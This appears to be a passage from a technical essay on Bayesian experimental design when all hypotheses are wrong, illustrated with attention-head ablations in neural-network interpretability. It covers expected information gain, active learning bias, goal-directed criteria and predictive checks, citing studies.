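Berk's data all come from one source, whereas in an interventional study the researcher chooses the source of each result. The divergence D(h) defined earlier therefore weights each intervention by its share of the study. Esponda and Pouzo prove the corresponding result for a learner who repeatedly chooses an action and observes its consequence: if the shares of her actions converge, her beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that fit best under those shares. Kleijn and van der Vaart's result for curves also depends on such weights, because the misfit they minimise is averaged over the distribution of inputs.

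For the three heads, the divergences from the truth are as follows.

| Intervention | Divergence of hypothesis A (bits) | Divergence of hypothesis B (bits) | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 1.08 | 0.45 | Hypothesis B |
| Ablate B | 0.22 | 1.49 | Hypothesis A |
| Ablate C | 1.20 | 1.20 | Neither |

Each ablation of A moves the log odds an average of 0.63 bits towards hypothesis B, and each ablation of B moves them an average of 1.27 bits towards hypothesis A. The two effects therefore cancel when the researcher ablates A twice as often as B. Hypothesis A wins in the long run if ablations of A make up less than two thirds of the runs that ablate A or B, and hypothesis B wins if they make up more. At exactly two thirds, she never settles on either hypothesis, like the learner with the coin. Ablations of C don't affect which hypothesis wins, because they add the same amount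 to both divergences.

Splitting 20 runs evenly, with flips at the real rates, gives odds of 81 to 1 in favor of hypothesis A. These odds are less extreme than either researcher got by ablating a single head, because the two kinds of result partly cancel.

The share of experiments given to each intervention has the same effect whether or not the researcher chose it deliberately. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) found that the frequency of past actions is the key to predicting how such a learner behaves.

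The shares can also depend on the results. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. He assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but the lines he considers don't include the true one. Real sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price. If he charges only 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, so he expects to earn more by charging 10. If he charges only 10, the best-fitting lines lead him to expect more from charging 2. Each price produces data that favour the other, so he never settles on either.

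A researcher who always ablates the head named by her leading hypothesis would behave like the seller. While she believes hypothesis A, she ablates A's head, which produces evidence for hypothesis B. Once she switches to B, she ablates B's head, and the results lead her back to A. In the long run, two thirds of her ablations are of A's head, because at that share the evidence for the two hypotheses balances.

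Suppose instead that she ablates the head that is irrelevant under her leading hypothesis, to confirm that it does nothing. If she believes in hypothesis A, she ablates head B, and the results favour hypothesis A. The same happens with A and B swapped, so either belief sustains itself. If she starts from even odds, and tosses a coin to choose the head whenever the odds are even, she has a 68% chance of becoming certain of hypothesis A and a 32% chance of becoming certain of hypothesis B. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, call such beliefs locally stable, meaning that a learner who starts close enough to one of them will very probably converge on it.

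### EIG does not choose sensible shares

Choosing interventions by expected information gain (EIG) does not prevent this, because EIG is the same for ablating A and ablating B, whatever the current odds.

The hypothesis the study converges on therefore depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the first item in an alphabetical list, it will ablate A every time and converge on hypothesis B, but if it tosses a coin, it will split the runs about evenly and converge on hypothesis A.

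A small change in the predictions removes the tie. Suppose the researcher changes her two predictions for the ablation of A from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.92 and 0.08. The ablation's starting EIG rises from 0.53 to 0.60 bits and stays above that of the ablation of B at every later step, so the adaptive loop always picks the ablation of A. After 20 runs with 8 flips, the odds are about 17,500 to 1 in favor of hypothesis B. Both new predictions are further from the real rate of 0.4 than the old ones, but they give a higher EIG because they are further apart and closer to 0 and 1.

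*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) similarly describes the general problem that, when the model is misspecified, EIG can favour designs that look highly informative under that model but do not provide that information when the data come from the real process.

### Interventions on which the hypotheses agree

The adaptive loop never ablates C, because the EIG of that ablation is zero whatever the other results are. Yet this ablation would show most clearly that both hypotheses are wrong.

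Even if the researcher ablated C on 20 prompts and the answer flipped on 10, the posterior odds would not change, because both hypotheses assign that result the same tiny probability. She would notice that both hypotheses fit the results poorly only if she separately compared the results with the predictions.

For the same reason, the criterion never tests an assumption that all the hypotheses share. In circuit research, the candidates usually share the large assumption that components outside all of the proposed circuits do not matter. Adding more circuits to the list gives the method more distinctions to test, but it still does not test any component that all of them leave out.

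An intervention can be neglected even when the hypotheses disagree slightly about its result. If they predicted flip rates of 0.05 and 0.06 for ablating C, its EIG would be about 0.0003 bits, against 0.53 for the other two interventions. More interventions can also become neglected during a study. When the probability of one hypothesis falls close to zero, its disagreements with the rest add almost nothing to EIG, and any intervention that ranked high only because of them drops to the bottom. If the early results were misleading, the loop will then rarely collect the data that could raise that hypothesis's probability again.

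### Simulated studies with a wrong model

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured how much adaptive design harms predictions when the model is wrong. They simulated data from a quadratic curve with random noise and fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. In each study, a learner took 100 measurements one at a time, updating its beliefs after each. One learner chose the input with the highest EIG, while another drew inputs at random from the range of interest, 0 to 100. They ran 1,000 studies, each with a new curve, and scored the fitted models by how well they predicted 100 new observations from across the range.

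With the quadratic and the cubic, which can both represent the true curve, the adaptive learner improved faster than the random one, but both ended equally good. With the straight line, which can't match the curve, the adaptive learner ended worse than the random one. Sloman and colleagues call the excess error active learning bias. It arises because adaptive sampling leads to a line that suits the few places where the learner measured, while random sampling leads to the best line for the whole range.

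A wrong model could cause this by choosing worse inputs or by drawing worse conclusions from the same inputs. The linear case separates the two. In a linear regression with known noise, EIG depends on where the learner has measured but not on what it found, so the learner could choose every input before the first measurement, and a more strongly curved truth cannot change those choices. The excess error still rose with the degree of misspecification, defined as the divergence of the best-fitting model from the truth, averaged over the range. The same lopsided inputs therefore do more harm when the model is further from the truth. Sloman and colleagues found the same relationship when they fitted quadratics to cubic data.

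They then raised the standard deviation of the noise assumed by the model from 100, its true value, to 1,000. The bias disappeared, and the adaptive learner did about as well as the random one. This could have happened because the learner now chose different inputs, so they repeated the simulation with the inputs chosen under the original noise level. The improvement was nearly the same, so almost all of it came from the wider predictions.

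The three-head example shows a limit to this remedy. If the predictions are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, then 20 ablations of A give odds of about 30 to 1 for hypothesis B, and 20 ablations of B give about 880 to 1 for hypothesis A. These odds are much less extreme, but the two researchers still reach opposite conclusions, and the favoured hypothesis still changes when two thirds of the ablations are of A. Sloman and colleagues scored predictions, and a model that predicts a wide spread loses less when its centre is in the wrong place. A researcher who wants to identify the right head still gets a wrong answer, though with less confidence. Tempering the likelihood has the same limit, since it only reduces the weight of each result.

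Their second setting is closer to a choice between mechanisms. A simulated person accepts or rejects gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and the learner picks each gamble from a set of 200. The learner's model assumes expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. When the simulated person followed this theory, adaptive design learned faster and without bias. When the person instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which distorts probabilities and gives losses extra weight, adaptive design did systematically worse than choosing gambles at random. More misspecification again predicted more bias, although less strongly than in the linear case, and the bias was smaller when the model assumed noisier choices. In a third, artificial task with yes-or-no outcomes, assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it.

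None of these simulations involved a neural network, and the size of the effect in neural networks is unknown. The gambling case is still a useful warning, because expected utility theory is a reasonable approximation that researchers use, yet the adaptive method did worse than picking gambles at random.

A lopsided dataset does not always do its full damage. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the squared prediction error of a fitted model into three parts:

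error = E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)]

Here f\* is the true function, f̄ is the best function in the model class, f̂ is the learned function, and the averages are over the inputs to be predicted. The first term is the error that remains even with the best function in the class. The second is the error from learning f̂ instead of f̄. The third is positive if these two errors tend to point in the same direction, and negative if they tend to offset each other. A skewed design can therefore be less harmful than the second term alone suggests. But f̂ still can't beat f̄, which is the best in the class by definition, and the researcher can't calculate the sign of the third term without knowing f\*.

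### Why a more informative experiment can do harm

The trouble with EIG also affects the most general ranking of experiments in statistics, which David Blackwell proposed in the 1950s. He called one experiment more informative than another if someone with the first result can imitate the second by adding noise, without knowing which hypothesis is true. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) restates his theorem that, with a finite list of possibilities, the first experiment is more informative exactly when it allows decisions that are at least as good on average, for every prior and every loss function. The principle that more information never hurts rests on this result.

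According to the researcher's hypotheses, the sharpened ablation of A is more informative than the ablation of B. She can imitate the ablation of B by ablating A, swapping "flip" and "no flip" in her record, and then reversing the record at random on about 2.4% of runs. Under either hypothesis, this exactly reproduces the predicted results of ablating B. The ablation of A therefore had the higher EIG at every step, and it would also have scored higher on any other sensible measure of information.

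The imitation fails on the real network. Ablating A flips 40% of answers, so the doctored record would show flips on about 60% of runs, while ablating B flips 30%. Blackwell's theorem is still correct, but the researcher applied it to probabilities that do not match the network's behavior.

When every hypothesis is wrong, adding data can also make the conclusion worse, even if the larger dataset contains the smaller one. Suppose a researcher wants to identify the hypothesis that fits better when she ablates A and B equally often, and the correct answer is hypothesis A. With no data, she guesses and is wrong half the time. If she ablates A on 20 prompts and picks the favoured hypothesis, guessing if there is a tie, she is wrong 81% of the time. With 100 prompts, she is wrong 98% of the time. The larger study is more informative, since she could reproduce the smaller one by discarding 80 results,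 but each of these increases in data makes her wrong more often.

Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that, for statistical experiments in general, when the model or the inference method is wrong, the designs ranked most informative can amplify bias and produce confident but incorrect conclusions. Blackwell monotonicity, the requirement that a more informative experiment never be worth less, no longer holds.

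Iqbal and Rainforth explain why a more informative experiment can do harm, although they focus mainly on data that somebody else will use. They split the expected loss from acting on a dataset into the loss a perfect user would suffer and the extra loss from using the data imperfectly. More information can only lower the first part, but it can raise the second, and the experiment does harm if the second rises by more than the first falls. Blackwell's guarantee assumes that the user takes the best action for every possible result, which makes the second part zero. Iqbal and Rainforth treat the failure that Callahan and Catanach found as a special case in which the experimenter is the imperfect user.

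A measure of an experiment's value can register harm only if it can go below zero. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, define such a measure, the expected generalized information gain. It draws the data from the true process and measures how far the researcher's update moves her towards or away from the conclusion that a correct analysis would reach. None of the hypotheses in the three-head example is correct, but we can adapt the idea by treating hypothesis A, which fits better under equal shares, as the right answer. Starting from even odds, one ablation of A under the original predictions then scores −1.05 bits, although its EIG was 0.53 bits.

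A single ablation of B has an expected score of −0.10 bits, even though it favours hypothesis A on average. The 30% of runs that flip the answer cut the probability of hypothesis A from 0.5 to 0.1, and this outweighs the smaller gains from the other runs. When predictions are overconfident, a single result can lower the score sharply even if the evidence points in the right direction in the long run.

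Callahan and Catanach found that this measure also violates the classical axioms for the value of an experiment, including Blackwell monotonicity. This is expected because a measure that always rose with information could not be used to detect harm from information. They propose more general axioms that the measure satisfies. However, a researcher needs the true process to calculate the measure. Catanach and Das suggest replacing the true process with a set of plausible alternatives, or testing how sensitive the result is to small changes in the model.

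### When the choice of interventions cannot change the winner

The two researchers disagreed because each ablation favoured a different hypothesis. Suppose that ablating A flipped 60% of answers instead of 40%, and that nothing else changed. This rate is closer to the 0.9 predicted by hypothesis A than to the 0.1 predicted by hypothesis B. Twenty ablations of A would now typically give 12 flips and odds of 6,561 to 1 for hypothesis A. Ablations of B also favour hypothesis A, so any mixture of the two ablations would too.

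Suppose the lists of hypotheses and interventions are finite, and one hypothesis is closest to the truth under every intervention that separates it from its rivals. Each run of such an intervention moves the odds in that hypothesis's favour on average, so a badly chosen design can slow the process down but cannot make a rival win in the long run. This holds even if the researcher uses past results to choose the next intervention. Frick and colleagues prove a broader theorem for cases where the data vary continuously with the learner's beliefs. They repeatedly eliminate any hypothesis that another one beats at every belief still under consideration. If only one hypothesis survives, beliefs converge on it from any starting point that gives every hypothesis some probability.

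The winning hypothesis in such a case can still be a poor description. When the flip rate for A is 60%, hypothesis A wins under every design, but ablating C still flips half of the answers.

A hypothesis that is exactly true always satisfies the condition. One that is nearly true usually does, but how close it must be depends on its rivals. If two hypotheses predict rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the first remains better supported as long as the real rate is above 0.5, so its prediction can be off by almost 0.4. If they predict 0.6 and 0.5, the boundary is at about 0.55, and an error of 0.06 is enough to reverse the result. Choosing interventions carelessly is therefore most dangerous when a study compares similar mechanisms, such as two circuits that share most of their heads.

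Frick and colleagues warn that even a vanishingly small error in the model can lead to an extreme failure when learners get less informative data as they grow more confident, for example because they economise on expensive observations. A researcher who moves to smaller or cheaper tests once she feels sure of a mechanism could face a similar problem.

The design also does no harm if the proportion of each intervention matches the purpose of the study, which is the idea behind representative sampling. If the researcher wants the hypothesis that best predicts an even mixture of the two ablations, she should run an even mixture. If she has already run an uneven one, she can calculate the odds separately for each intervention. In the example, the ablations of A would favour hypothesis B and the ablations of B would favour hypothesis A, so she would see that the combined odds depend on how many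 of each she ran.

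## Interventions spent on distinctions that do not matter

Expected information gain (EIG) gives equal weight to every bit of information about the hypotheses, whether or not it helps answer the researcher's question. A study that selects interventions by EIG can therefore use many of its runs to resolve distinctions that don't matter to that question.

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether to edit head A or head B, but her hypotheses also differ on whether the information both heads use reaches them directly from an early layer or through a relay head. She can test this by cutting the direct route. The answer should flip with probability 0.99 if the direct route carries the information, and with probability 0.01 if the relay does. She gives each head and each route a probability of 0.5 and treats the two questions as independent, so she has four combined hypotheses with a probability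 of 0.25 each.

Cutting the direct route has an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.92 bits, because its outcome has an entropy of 1 bit before the run and 0.08 bits once the route is known. Ablating head A has an EIG of 0.53 bits, so the adaptive loop cuts the route first. But the result doesn't help decide which head to edit, because a flip has probability 0.5 under both hypothesis A and hypothesis B after averaging over the two routes.

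If one of the two routes carries the whole effect, the waste is small. After a single test, one route has a probability of 0.99, the EIG of repeating the test falls to 0.06 bits, and the loop moves on to the heads. But circuits have many connections, and with 50 independent wiring questions like this one, the loop would test all 50 before it first ablated a head.

### A question without an answer

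Misspecification prolongs the waste. Suppose the network uses both routes, and removing the direct one changes the answer on half of the prompts. Each changed answer multiplies the odds for the direct route by 99, and each unchanged answer divides them by 99. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, the log odds follow a random walk that keeps returning to zero.

After one run the question looks nearly settled, but half the time the second run cancels the first and the expected information gain (EIG) returns to 0.92 bits. After 20 runs with 10 flips, the odds are even and the EIG is as high as it was before the study began.

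If one of the wiring hypotheses were true, it would take about four wiring runs on average for the odds to reach 99⁴ to one. If the outcomes are coin flips instead, it takes 16. If the loop chooses between ablating A and ablating B by tossing a coin, it makes about 32 ablations on average in the same period, so a third of the study has gone to a question that none of the listed hypotheses answers correctly. Stopping early doesn't help much, because the researcher then becomes confident in whichever route chance favoured.

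### How many explanations fit one network

There is good evidence that a network can contain several structures capable of the same task. This is a problem for the wiring question, which assumes that only one route performs the task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

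They first enumerated the network's circuits and ran each as if it were a separate network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each of the 85 by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. On average they found 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the variables in those algorithms. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score on interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

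As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

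The problem does not seem to be confined to these networks, which are tiny compared with language models. Makou and colleagues studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and concluded that it probably persists at larger sizes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two interventions, zero ablation and resampling, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

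However, the 45,543 valid explanations do not necessarily conflict. "This circuit can compute XOR by itself" may be true of 85 circuits at once. They conflict only when the researcher makes a stronger claim, such as that the network relies on this circuit and that ablating anything outside it will have no effect. Some of these conflicts can be tested. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different defensible analyses and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

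### Which rival hypotheses waste runs

Suppose a researcher lists the 85 XOR circuits as separate hypotheses, and they all make the same prediction for every intervention she can perform. She has 6.4 bits of uncertainty about which circuit is right, and no run can reduce it. The EIG for distinguishing these circuits is therefore zero, so the loop runs no interventions to tell them apart.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a related result that does not depend on a prior. They measure the information distance between a mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make a given claim about it false. If this distance is zero for the available experiments, no number of runs can establish the claim. In one example, two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, have exactly the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay,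 so input–output tests at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Hypotheses that are tied under one set of interventions may therefore become distinguishable when a new intervention is added.

Indistinguishable hypotheses can still distort the prior. If the researcher lists 85 versions of hypothesis A and one version of hypothesis B, and gives every entry the same probability, hypothesis A starts with a probability of almost 0.99. She should first divide the probability between A and B, and then divide each share among the versions of that hypothesis.

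Runs go to waste when hypotheses differ only in the details of an assumed likelihood. Suppose two entries on the list describe the same mechanism but differ in the share of answers that a certain ablation should flip, 95% in one and 70% in the other. The mechanism implies neither number, and both are guesses about unusual prompts. The EIG for telling the entries apart is still 0.09 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for ablating head A once the odds between A and B reach 81 to 1.

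If the real flip rate were 40%, the results would favour the 70% entry after a few runs and the waste would end. But if it were close to 85%, the results would favour neither entry and the log odds would wander as they did in the wiring test. The waste therefore lasts longest when two hypotheses are about equally wrong. Merging entries that describe the same mechanism removes the problem, but a researcher can't always tell in advance which distinctions don't matter.

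### Information about the purpose question alone

She can instead change what the criterion measures. Let *q* be the answer to the purpose question, which here is "edit A" or "edit B". The goal-directed version of EIG is the expected fall in uncertainty about *q* alone:

EIG_q(d) = H(q) − Σ p(y | d) H(q | y, d), summed over outcomes *y*

To calculate it, she groups the hypotheses by their answer to the purpose question and averages their predictions within each group. The full EIG is this quantity plus the information the intervention is expected to give about everything else once *q* is known.

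| Intervention | EIG about the whole list (bits) | EIG about which head to edit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the direct route | 0.92 | 0 |
| Ablate A | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ablate B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ablate C | 0 | 0 |

The researcher does not have to decide in advance that wiring is irrelevant. Suppose she believes the direct route has a probability of 0.8 if head A carries the answer and 0.2 if head B does. Cutting the route would then give indirect evidence about the heads, with a goal-directed EIG of 0.27 bits, and the criterion would rank it below the ablations of A and B.

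*Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) credits the idea to Bernardo (1979) and extends it to choosing a sequence of interventions together instead of one at a time. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, show how to estimate the criterion when the goal is to predict a quantity that depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way.

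The difference from ordinary EIG can be arbitrarily large. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, consider a flexible model of an unknown curve in which distant points are almost unrelated. The analyst cares only about the curve between 0 and 1 but measures it at M, 2M, 3M, ..., M². As M grows, the measurements' total information about the curve increases without limit, while their information about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

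They also found the problem in image classification and similar tasks, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. Ordinary EIG tended to select obscure examples, so accuracy fell as the pool of candidates grew, and it could do worse than choosing at random. Their alternative measures information about predictions on inputs drawn from a stated target distribution. This matters for neural networks because an intervention includes a choice of prompt. A researcher who can pick from millions of prompts may find that those with the highest EIG are strange ones on which her hypotheses disagree but which nobody will ever give to the model.

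*Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch and colleagues, 2022) applied goal-directed EIG to causal models. The analyst specifies a query, which can be the whole causal graph, the presence of one arrow or the effect of one variable on another. The method then picks the intervention with the highest EIG about that query, averaging over the rest of the model.

In one simulation with an unknown causal graph, Toth and colleagues tested a goal-directed design on a single query, which was how one variable responds when another is set to values between 2 and 5. They compared it with random interventions, passive observation, and designs for learning the graph or the full model. Across 30 runs, the goal-directed design estimated the answer most accurately and the full-model design came second. In a harder version where no method could intervene on the cause itself, the goal-directed design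 was clearly ahead from about the tenth experiment. Toth and colleagues still consider the full-model design a reasonable choice for an analyst who doesn't yet know the query.

These results show that asking a narrower question saves data, but not that it protects against wrong hypotheses. Toth and colleagues drew the true causal models from the same prior that the method used, so the true model was always among the candidates.

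The best evidence from neural networks comes from He and colleagues, who compared broad and narrow tests without using EIG. They tested claims such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer" on six models from the GPT-2 family. Both tests were valid. The broad test combined the evidence about every candidate set of heads, including the many that the claim does not depend on, while the narrow test needed only one set that worked. Given identical interventions, the broad test needed 5 to 143 times as many runs as the narrow test in these models.

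They then tested 223 claims on larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. One kind of claim, which resembled a decision about what to edit, was that removing a single direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Testing this claim took 120 to 200 runs in each of the five models that refused most harmful requests. A researcher who wanted to know only whether such an edit exists would not need to understand the rest of the refusal mechanism.

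### From an answer to a decision

An intervention can provide information about the purpose question without changing what the researcher does. For example, raising the probability that A is the right head from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the uncertainty about *q*, but she would edit A in either case. She could instead value each intervention by how much she expects it to improve her decision.

*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) proposes one such method, GoBOED. For each possible experiment, it simulates the results, finds the best decision after each result and calculates the average loss from those decisions. It then selects the experiment with the lowest average loss. The decisions must satisfy safety or performance limits that depend on the unknown parameters, for example with 90% probability.

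Go and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, directions of uncertainty that do not affect these limits contribute nothing to the signal that the method uses to improve a design. They illustrate this with a sensor locating a source on a map when only the source's vertical position matters. EIG peaks sharply at the centre of the map. The decision-based criterion is almost equally good along a broad horizontal band, because moving the sensor sideways mostly changes what it reveals about the source's horizontal position.

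In a simulated epidemic, the analyst could measure infections on one day before setting quarantine rates. Maximizing EIG meant measuring on day 5, but measuring between about days 7 and 11 led to the best policies, with little difference among those days. In a drug-dosing problem, maximizing EIG meant measuring at hour 17, and any time from about hour 15 to hour 23 gave a nearly optimal dose, with the latest hours slightly better. The choice of criterion therefore mattered more in the epidemic.

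GoBOED makes a single measurement, and its theorem covers only cases where the relevant part of the parameters is a linear projection. "Model uncertainty" in the title means uncertainty about a model's parameters, assuming its equations are right. A researcher with a short list of mechanisms could calculate the expected loss for each intervention directly and would not need the paper's optimisation techniques.

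But looking only one step ahead is a serious limitation in a study with many small runs. Suppose one ablation has moved the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of hypothesis A. The next result will either raise them to 81 to 1 or return them to even. Neither outcome would make the researcher prefer B, so a single further run has no expected benefit for the decision. Every other available intervention also has zero value, so the procedure stops after one run, even though a longer series could well change her mind. By contrast, the goal-directed EIG of another ablation is still 0.21 bits.

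As a compromise, *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021) measures information about which decision is best, instead of the expected improvement from making it. In the example, this measure gives the same numbers as the goal-directed EIG above, because "A is the right head" and "editing A is best" are the same statement.

In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) found that this criterion can produce confident but fragile decisions. They were concerned that hidden or poorly modelled influences may change which option is best, so they redefine the best decision as the one with the best worst-case outcome when certain variables move by up to a chosen amount. They then choose experiments that give the most information about that decision.

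In one simulation by Harikumar and colleagues, a learner chose among three options for each new case. The ordinary decision-based criterion had the highest accuracy and the least remaining uncertainty on undisturbed cases. When the researchers disturbed the selected variable, the ordinary criterion's performance fell sharply, and the robust criterion did best both on average and in the worst cases. The option preferred under the ordinary criterion also changed more often as data arrived. On medical data about osteoarthritis patients, the robust version did as well as the alternatives or better, although it became too pessimistic when the researchers allowed for very large disturbances.

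The same change would make sense for a researcher who plans to edit a head and tests prompts with one sentence template, but needs the edit to work with several. Her purpose question would then be which head has the larger effect in its least favourable template, and she would choose interventions to answer that. However, Harikumar and colleagues assume that the analyst can identify the variables that might change and say by how much. Their method would protect her against a list of templates, but not against a third head she has never considered.

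### What a narrow question can hide

A researcher who ignores everything outside the purpose question may also miss facts she needs to interpret her results. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues study this danger in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023). A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the data but is of no interest in itself.

In a variation on the example, hypothesis A is true but head A has a backup, so ablating head A flips only 20% of answers. The researcher gives a backup a probability of only 0.1. Under hypothesis A, she expects a flip rate of 0.9 without a backup and 0.2 with one, for a weighted average of 0.83. Hypothesis B still predicts 0.1, which is much closer to the real rate, so the early results point to the wrong head.

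Sloman and colleagues express the average information gained about the right answer as a difference between two divergences:

gain = D(truth, overall prediction) − D(truth, prediction of the right answer)

The overall prediction, averaged over hypotheses A and B, is 0.465. Its divergence from the real flip rate is 0.22 bits, and hypothesis A's is 1.38 bits. The first ablation therefore has an average gain of −1.16 bits. Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference and prove that under some conditions there is no limit to how large it can be.

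The researcher's list contains the truth, so with enough data she will reach the right answer. But the version of hypothesis A with a backup starts at odds of 1 to 10 against hypothesis B and gains only 0.064 bits per run, so it needs about 50 ablations to reach even odds. She could avoid most of these by using a few runs to look for the backup. If she found it, she could ablate it together with head A and get a much clearer result. However, a test that reveals only whether a backup exists has a goal-directed EIG of zero when its result is equally likely under hypotheses A and B.

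Sloman and colleagues found that negative interference was common when they simulated estimating one coefficient in a regression, learning a person's preferences, and learning how quickly a curve varies. They drew the true values from the learner's own prior, yet in 42%, 25% and 58% of cases respectively, an observation left the learner worse off on average. In theory, goal-directed design still helps when averaged over all cases, but a researcher studies one network, which may be one of the cases where it hurts. Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between learning about the target and learning about the nuisance parameters, but they give no tested rule for when to switch.

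A side question deserves runs if its answer changes what the researcher should expect when she ablates head A. Whether a backup exists matters for this reason, but she can leave unresolved how information reaches both heads, since that does not affect what she should expect.

A researcher who asks a narrow question can also miss signs that every hypothesis on her list is wrong. Suppose 20 wiring runs would produce 10 flips. Both wiring hypotheses would fail badly, since one predicts about 20 flips and the other almost none. That failure would be a useful warning, because a network with two working routes may also have several working heads, contrary to the assumption behind hypotheses A and B. But if she follows the goal-directed criterion, she never cuts the route, so she misses the warning.

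Missing the warning is a real drawback, but it is a weak reason to return to ordinary EIG. Ordinary EIG would produce the warning only because the wiring question happened to be on the list, and the posterior alone would not reveal it. Neither criterion would ever select an ablation of head C or correct the imbalance between ablations of A and B. It would be better to reserve some of the runs saved on wiring for interventions meant solely to test the hypotheses' predictions.

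## Checking whether all the hypotheses are failing

Posterior odds only compare the hypotheses with each other, so they cannot show that every hypothesis is bad. The 20 ablations of head A, with 8 flips, favoured hypothesis B by 6,561 to 1. We can also score each hypothesis by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the observed result. Over the 20 runs, the total loss was 28.40 bits for hypothesis B and 41.08 bits for hypothesis A. The odds reflect only the difference of 12.68 bits, so they would be the same if both losses were 100 bits higher.

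Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that analysts cannot tell what is wrong with candidate models from their posterior probabilities, so they have to compare a fitted model with the data as a separate step. In their own work on American voters, an early model let states differ in how Republican they were but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. They discovered the error by graphing the survey responses beside the fitted curves, and never calculated the probability that any of their models was true. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they learned that the voting gap between rich and poor is much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

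### Comparing results with predictions

A predictive check compares the observed results with what a hypothesis predicts. Statisticians usually simulate many datasets from the fitted model and see whether the real one looks unusual among them. With a short list of hypotheses and only flips to count, the researcher can calculate the probabilities directly. Under hypothesis B, the expected number of flips in 20 ablations of A is about 2, and the probability of 8 or more is about 0.0004.

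Log loss leads to the same conclusion. Hypothesis B's loss averaged 1.42 bits a run, three times the 0.47 bits expected if it were true. Log loss is convenient because the researcher can add it up over interventions with different predicted flip rates. She should still check each intervention separately, since an unexpectedly low loss on one can offset a high loss on another.

Her colleague ablated head B 20 times, saw 6 flips, and ended with odds of 43 million to 1 for hypothesis A. Under that hypothesis, the probability of 6 or more flips is 0.011. This is suspicious, but much less so than 0.0004, even though the colleague's odds are thousands of times more extreme than hers.

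*On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) warns that a predictive check uses the data twice, to fit the model and to test it, so the analyst has to choose the test statistic carefully. Suppose the researcher estimated the flip rate from the results instead of fixing it at 0.1. The hypothesis would then predict the 8 flips in 20 that she observed, and the total could never count against it. She would need to test a feature of the data that the fit does not match automatically. If half of the prompts used one sentence template and half used another, she could count the flips in each. If the template made no difference, the probability of all 8 flips falling in the same template would be only 0.0007.

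*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends such checks on groupings the model leaves out. More generally, it favours checks that a model would probably fail if it were misleading about the questions the analyst cares about most.

Subgroups are worth checking in language models. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits. He measured the importance of each connection separately for all 64 combinations of lengths and found about five groups of problems with similar patterns of importance. For example, problems with a longer first number differed from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A hypothesis that passes on one kind of addition problem could therefore fail on another. Rai and colleagues point out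 that the usual workflow for finding circuits has no step for checking whether the model processes all the examples the same way.

A researcher can't tell from a failed check alone what to change. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that analysts may then have little guidance on how to build a better model. For example, Hypothesis B may have failed because its mechanism is wrong, or only because 0.1 was a poor guess about unusual prompts.

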